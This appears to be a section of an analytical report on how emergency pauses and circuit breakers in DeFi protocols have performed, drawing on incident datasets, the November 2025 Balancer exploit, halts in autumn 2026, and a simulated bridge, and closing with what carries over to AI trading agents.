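Tomašev and colleagues do not define "non-essential" in their description of the breaker. For agents with loans, repayments would have to count as essential and should be exempt from the higher transaction costs. Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the monitoring details from agents to prevent gaming. That is possible for an off-chain monitor but not for limits in a public smart contract.

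Tomašev and colleagues propose the graded halts but report no trial of them. China's experience is a reason for caution, because its breakers were also graded, and the index fell quickly from the first level to the second as soon as trading resumed.

Simulations by You and colleagues tested their bridge's graded responses. In its restricted mode, the bridge doubles its slippage settings and can raise the deduction it applies to collateral from 0.3% to 5%. They report that the design cut the worst-case shortfall by 73% compared with an ordinary bridge and preserved 104.5% of transaction volume during stress. The volume figure is doubtful because real users would probably trade less when the deduction was up to 17 times as large. The simulations also did not include trading agents that could anticipate a restriction and rush to trade before it took effect.

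## How pauses have performed in real incidents

In the early years of DeFi, pauses rarely stopped thefts in time, which makes side effects like these harder to accept. Zhou and colleagues found that 87 of the 183 victims in their data, or 48%, had an emergency pause. Fifty-one of those victims used it within 48 hours of the start of the attack, but only one did within the first hour.

| Time from the start of the attack to the pause | Protocols | Running share of the 87 that could pause |
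|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 1 | 1% |
| 1 to 6 hours | 24 | 29% |
| 6 to 12 hours | 11 | 41% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 7 | 49% |
| 24 to 48 hours | 8 | 59% |

The median of the 51 pauses came more than six hours into the attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest that protocols lacked tools for detecting attacks as they happened. The figures may overstate some teams' delays, because the researchers relied on public sources and could have missed unannounced pauses. Other teams may have had no reason to hurry, if the attacker had already emptied the contract in a single transaction.

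Faster responses seem to have helped. In one statistical model, harm fell as "reactive defence" rose. But that variable combines how quickly a protocol paused with whether it disclosed the incident, so the result does not isolate the effect of the pause.

Defenders often had a chance to act before any money moved. In 103 attacks, or 56%, the attacker deployed a contract in one transaction and used it in a later one. In between, anyone could read the attack code. For attacks that exploited only a protocol's design, this window averaged about an hour. A single case of 26.5 hours accounts for most of that average, so the typical window was probably minutes.

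Zhou and colleagues counted 18 incidents in which a monitor could have given a warning by flagging contracts at least 80% similar to those used in past attacks. They compared attack contracts only with one another, so the number of harmless contracts that would also have matched is unknown. They also suggested that attackers saw no need to combine the two transactions because no tool could yet analyse a new contract in time. Attackers have more reason to combine them as monitors improve, so the 56% figure may already be out of date.

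### Who intervened, and how much they saved

Elem and Talmon have more recent data on 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They set aside 104 that no emergency power could have stopped, such as the collapse of the Terra blockchain's stablecoin and frauds by a project's own developers. The remaining 601 cost $9.6 billion. Somebody used an emergency power in 130 of them, and in 52 of those cases the timing and outcome were documented well enough for close analysis.

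Each case has a "containment success" score between 0% and 100%. From the individual scores, this appears to be roughly the share of the money that defenders froze or recovered. The Cetus theft, for example, scored 73%, and validators froze $162 million of the $220 million taken. The published success rates are averages of these scores, so a rate of 38% does not mean that 38% of interventions worked.

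| Who intervened | Cases | Average success | Typical time to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | 38.0% | About 30 minutes |
| Delegated body | 9 | 54.4% | 60 to 90 minutes |
| Governance vote | 5 | 87.8% | Days to weeks |

Votes look best here, even though they are far too slow to stop a theft, because most of the five dealt with money that somebody else had already secured. Validators had frozen the Cetus funds before the vote, and Gnosis Chain's 2025 fork also recovered frozen assets. A third vote, MakerDAO's response to the fall in USDC's price in 2023, did not involve a theft. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that these successes are closer to recovery than to containment.

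Elem and Talmon call delegated bodies the "empirical sweet spot", but nine cases are too few to support this. If scores vary by about 40 percentage points between cases, which is plausible when many are near 0% or 100%, the 16-point gap between delegated bodies and signer sets has a standard error of about 15 points. Classification also matters, because a single case can shift an average of nine by up to 11 points. They moved one case into the delegated-body group after a reviewer questioned their classification.

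The comparison by scope is more informative because it includes medians:

| Scope of the intervention | Mean success | Median success | Median time to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account or one feature | 43.5% | 25.8% | 90 minutes |
| A whole protocol or network | 40.4% | 10.0% | 114 minutes |

In half of the broad interventions, defenders saved 10% of the money or less. The mean is four times as high because a minority of interventions saved nearly everything, so it overstates what a pause usually saves depositors.

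Narrow interventions did at least as well as broad ones, which is mildly encouraging for an owner who would rather pause an agent than a whole vault. However, defenders can freeze a single account only when they know which one holds the stolen money, and those cases may be easier anyway.

### Why the newer figures look better

The median of 30 minutes for signer sets is not directly comparable with the six hours or more in the older data. Zhou and colleagues measure from the start of the attack, whereas Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert, which can come days later.

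Elem and Talmon also chose the 52 cases partly because verified timings were available. Teams that publish a minute-by-minute account are probably better organised than teams that publish nothing. Monitoring has improved since 2022, but these figures don't measure the improvement.

The choice of cases also affects the success scores. The 130 incidents with an intervention averaged about $58 million, compared with $4.4 million for the other 471. People evidently make more effort, or receive more help, when more money is at stake. Validators might not halt a blockchain to protect a $10 million vault.

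More importantly, the scores leave out protocols that had a pause but failed to use it. A fair test would count those as failures. In Zhou and colleagues' older data, 36 of the 87 protocols that could pause did not do so within 48 hours.

Two timed cases show how quickly a fairly good response can happen. In October 2024, thieves used compromised hardware wallets to take 50 million dollars from the lending protocol Radiant Capital. Radiant's council took nearly two hours, from 15:46 to 17:40 UTC, to contain the theft on every affected blockchain. In May 2025, Cork Protocol paused its remaining markets within roughly an hour of an alert. The attacker had already drained the targeted market, so the pause protected only the others.

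### A few thefts dominate the losses

Fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents account for about 80% of the losses. Elem and Talmon describe this pattern as a power law with an exponent of about 1.33. If this is the exponent of the distribution's tail, a loss ten times as large is only about 21 times as rare. Under a normal distribution, losses far above the average would be too rare to affect the total much.

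The exact curve is doubtful. Elem and Talmon report a p-value below 0.001 from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far data depart from a proposed distribution. They treat this as confirmation of the fit, but a value that low would normally count against it. The concentration of losses does not depend on the curve, because it comes from adding up the incidents.

How often a type of pause works is a poor measure of how much money it saves. A type that worked in 90% of incidents could still prevent less than half of the total losses if it failed in the largest few. One more large theft could also substantially change any estimate of how much money pauses save.

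### The Balancer exploit of November 2025

The attack on Balancer allows an unusually direct comparison because attackers found a flaw in two groups of pools and the team could pause only one of them. The pools held tokens of similar value, such as different versions of staked ether. The team's power to pause each pool expired after a fixed time. By 3 November, it had expired for the older version 5 pools but not for the version 6 pools.

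The Record reports that Balancer had about 10 audits, while the headline of CryptoSlate's *How 11 audits couldn’t stop Balancer’s $128 million hack redefining DeFi risks* gives 11. Neither count shows how many auditors read the faulty code. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, say that OpenZeppelin's audits covered versions from before Balancer introduced the flaw.

The flaw was in how the pools rounded numbers during swaps. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* explains that the attacker repeated swaps in batches to magnify the error, built up an inflated balance inside Balancer and withdrew it. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) argues that the usual rule of rounding in the protocol's favour is no longer enough to catch such cases. It recommends monitoring and secondary controls as well as better testing.

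Crypto Radar News (2025) gives this timeline for the response:

| Time (UTC), 3 November | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:46 | First detection |
| 08:06 | Emergency controls trigger for the version 6 pools |
| 08:07 | All version 6 pools on the affected networks are on pause |

SecurityWeek's *DeFi Protocol Balancer Starts Recovering Funds Stolen in $128 Million Heist* puts the attack at 07:48, two minutes after the supposed detection, so at least one of these times is slightly wrong. Either way, the pause came about 20 minutes later.

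The delay before the pause was long for an automated system. Crypto Radar News and Rekt's *Balancer* credit the pause to emergency controls from Hypernative, a monitoring company, but Elem and Talmon write that Balancer's team triggered it after Hypernative detected the attack. Waiting for a person's approval could account for much of the delay. Once the controls were triggered, the pause took a minute to reach every version 6 pool.

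The best available breakdown of the money is in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, which summarises Balancer's own post-mortem:

| What happened to the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Attackers took it, mainly from version 5 pools | $121.1 million |
| Rescuers later recovered part of it | About $26.4 million |
| It stayed in version 6 pools after the pause | $19.3 million |

Subtracting the recovered money from the amount stolen leaves a loss of about 94.7 million dollars, which matches the 94.8 million that Elem and Talmon cite from Balancer's post-mortem. AMBCrypto says the attackers kept only 75.4 million because it subtracts the total of the last two rows, 45.7 million, which includes 19.3 million in the version 6 pools that nobody had stolen. Other estimates of the initial theft differ partly because they cover different things. CertiK's total of about 130 million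 includes 16.2 million from Beets and BEX, two copies of Balancer.

The stolen and protected money totals about $140 million, and the pause protected 14% of it. That is probably an upper limit, because without the pause the attackers might not have managed to take everything in the version 6 pools, and rescuers might have recovered some of what they took.

The remaining depositors could still withdraw after the pause, and AMBCrypto reports that large investors, including Crypto.com and Ether.fi, did so safely. Balancer also disabled the contracts that created new version 6 pools, because pausing existing pools would not have stopped anyone from creating more with the same flaw.

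If the version 5 pools could still have been paused, a pause would presumably have saved some money, but how much is unclear. The attackers had about 20 minutes before the emergency controls triggered. They could also see in advance when the ability to pause each pool expired, which gave them a reason to start with pools that nobody could pause. The version 6 pools may have survived partly because the attackers did not start with them.

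### Recovering money after the pause

Other organisations recovered more of Balancer's money than the pause protected. StakeWise, which issued two of the stolen tokens, used its control over them to recover roughly $21 million worth about 90 minutes after the exploit began, including 73.5% of the stolen amount of one token and all of the other. White-hat hackers recovered another $4.6 million, in some cases by getting their transactions processed before the attackers'.

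Validators also halted Berachain, where BEX operated, and the board that oversees Gnosis Chain's bridge stopped major tokens from leaving. Gnosis Chain then took about 30 days to carry out a fork, which recovered a reported $9.4 million. The final loss was about $85 million if Balancer's post-mortem had not already included this recovery.

StakeWise could help only because it still controlled its tokens after issuing them. Its team later started a vote on giving up that power.

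### Halts in autumn 2026

The results of more recent halts varied widely. In *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, White describes how someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain that had been in maintenance mode since June. The tokens were enough to pass a vote giving the buyer control of two applications holding $9.5 million. Neutron stopped soon afterward, and validators then halted Cosmos Hub, a separate blockchain that had received some of the money.

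The same page describes a much larger incident on Liquid Network, a sidechain (a separate blockchain linked to Bitcoin). Basis Desk's *Taylor Monahan Urges Crypto Circuit Breakers Over Audits* (2026) mentions two smaller halts, at the trading platform Lighter and at sBOLD, a vault run by K3 Capital. The article is AI-generated and relies on one other news report, so its details are less certain.

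| Case | What prompted the halt | When the halt came | Lost | Kept or recovered | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron and Cosmos Hub, September | A hostile vote | Soon after the attack | $1.8 million | Up to $7.7 million | About 24 hours for Cosmos Hub |
| Liquid Network, September | An unauthorised withdrawal of 3,998.5 bitcoin | After the withdrawal | About $48 million | About $272 million, returned by the attackers | No figure |
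| Lighter, November | Unusual activity with a stolen trading key | Before the money left for good | No figure | About $5 million | No figure |
| sBOLD, November | An outside security firm's alert | After the initial theft | At least $3.43 million | No figure | No figure |

The Neutron case is the clearest success. The attacker could not move most of the money out before the networks stopped, and validators moved about 1.73 million ATOM, Cosmos Hub's own token, from the attacker's wallet to one that several companies control together. The attacker still kept 89 times the cost of the voting tokens. Everyone else on Cosmos Hub lost access for a day, including anyone who needed to repay a loan there.

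The attack used a vote that was valid under Neutron's rules, so no contract had to malfunction. If a vault's token holders can vote to change an agent's limits, the agent's owner should check how much it would cost to buy enough votes.

On Liquid Network, the attackers called themselves friendly hackers and returned 3,400 bitcoin after an exchange of messages. The halt made it harder for them to cash out, which may have encouraged them to negotiate, but it did not by itself recover any money. Elem and Talmon similarly treat the 2023 theft of $197 million from the lending protocol Euler as a recovery by negotiation. Counting such cases as successful pauses would greatly exaggerate what pauses can do.

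Pausing clearly failed in the Chainflip theft the same season. The exchange finished stopping its services nearly two hours after the first theft, when its two vaults were already empty.

### The simulated bridge

Simulations give more favourable results than real incidents. The ASAS-BridgeAMM paper (You et al.) claims a 73% reduction in worst-case insolvency for its bridge, the one with graded responses described earlier. That figure comes from 54,700 simulated swaps run against 547 days of historical prices, using a small pool of 10 bitcoin and 420,000 dollars in USDC.

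The 73% figure does not follow from the published results. The paper reports a maximum bad debt of 0.19% of collateral with its design, compared with "Unbounded 5%+" for an ordinary bridge. A fall from 5% to 0.19% would be a 96% reduction. For 73% to be correct, the ordinary bridge's bad debt would have to be about 0.7%. The paper also lists 73% as the design's target and does not explain why the result matched it exactly.

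The replay by You et al. includes a four-day period covering the Orbit Chain theft of January 2024, in which attackers with stolen validator keys took $81 million. The breaker tripped eight times during those four days, but this does not establish that it would have stopped the theft, because the replay used market prices and simulated swaps, not the attackers' actual transactions. Their worked example assumes that the theft would come with a 15-minute message delay, which would put the bridge into its restricted mode. But an attacker with stolen keys may be able to send withdrawals with no unusual delay.

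Restricted mode's larger deduction would cost the thief only about 2.35% more per swap, which would hardly deter someone spending stolen money. Most of the protection would have to come from the withdrawal limits.

You et al. also ran 100,000 random scenarios, and the bridge stayed solvent in every one. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below 0.003%, but only for the price falls, delays and swap sizes in the model. Their mathematical proof limits losses to 5.5% of collateral per settlement period. For depositors, that bound deserves more weight than the much smaller simulated loss of 0.19%, although the proof also depends on assumptions about how the bridge works.

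### What carries over to agents

Almost all of this evidence concerns thefts from ordinary protocols. Zhou and colleagues' data ends in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. None of the cases Elem and Talmon describe in detail involves a circuit breaker stopping an agent from making bad trades.

Of the cases with a reported saving, Lighter is the closest to an incident involving an AI agent. The attacker had one trader's API key, which lets software trade on a person's behalf, and the platform's automated safeguard detected the unusual activity. The theft of an agent's key could look much the same to an exchange. But Basis Desk doesn't say how long it took to halt withdrawals or whether the trader was using an AI agent. Bankr's shutdown did involve an agent, but there is no measurement of how much money it saved.

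The pause itself should work equally well for an agent, but detecting an attack may be harder. A hijacked agent already has permission to trade, so the attacker does not need to deploy a new contract, and the early warning that was available in 56% of the older attacks would often be missing.

However, limits on an agent can give defenders more time than most protocols had. Suppose the example vault's agent starts buying ether at a price 10% too high and spreads its 20 daily trades evenly, one every 72 minutes. A pause 30 minutes after the first trade would limit the loss to about $18,000, while a pause just after six hours would allow six trades and a loss of about $109,000. Defenders can count on this extra time only if the contract enforces a gap between trades, as the earlier example of a trade in every block showed.
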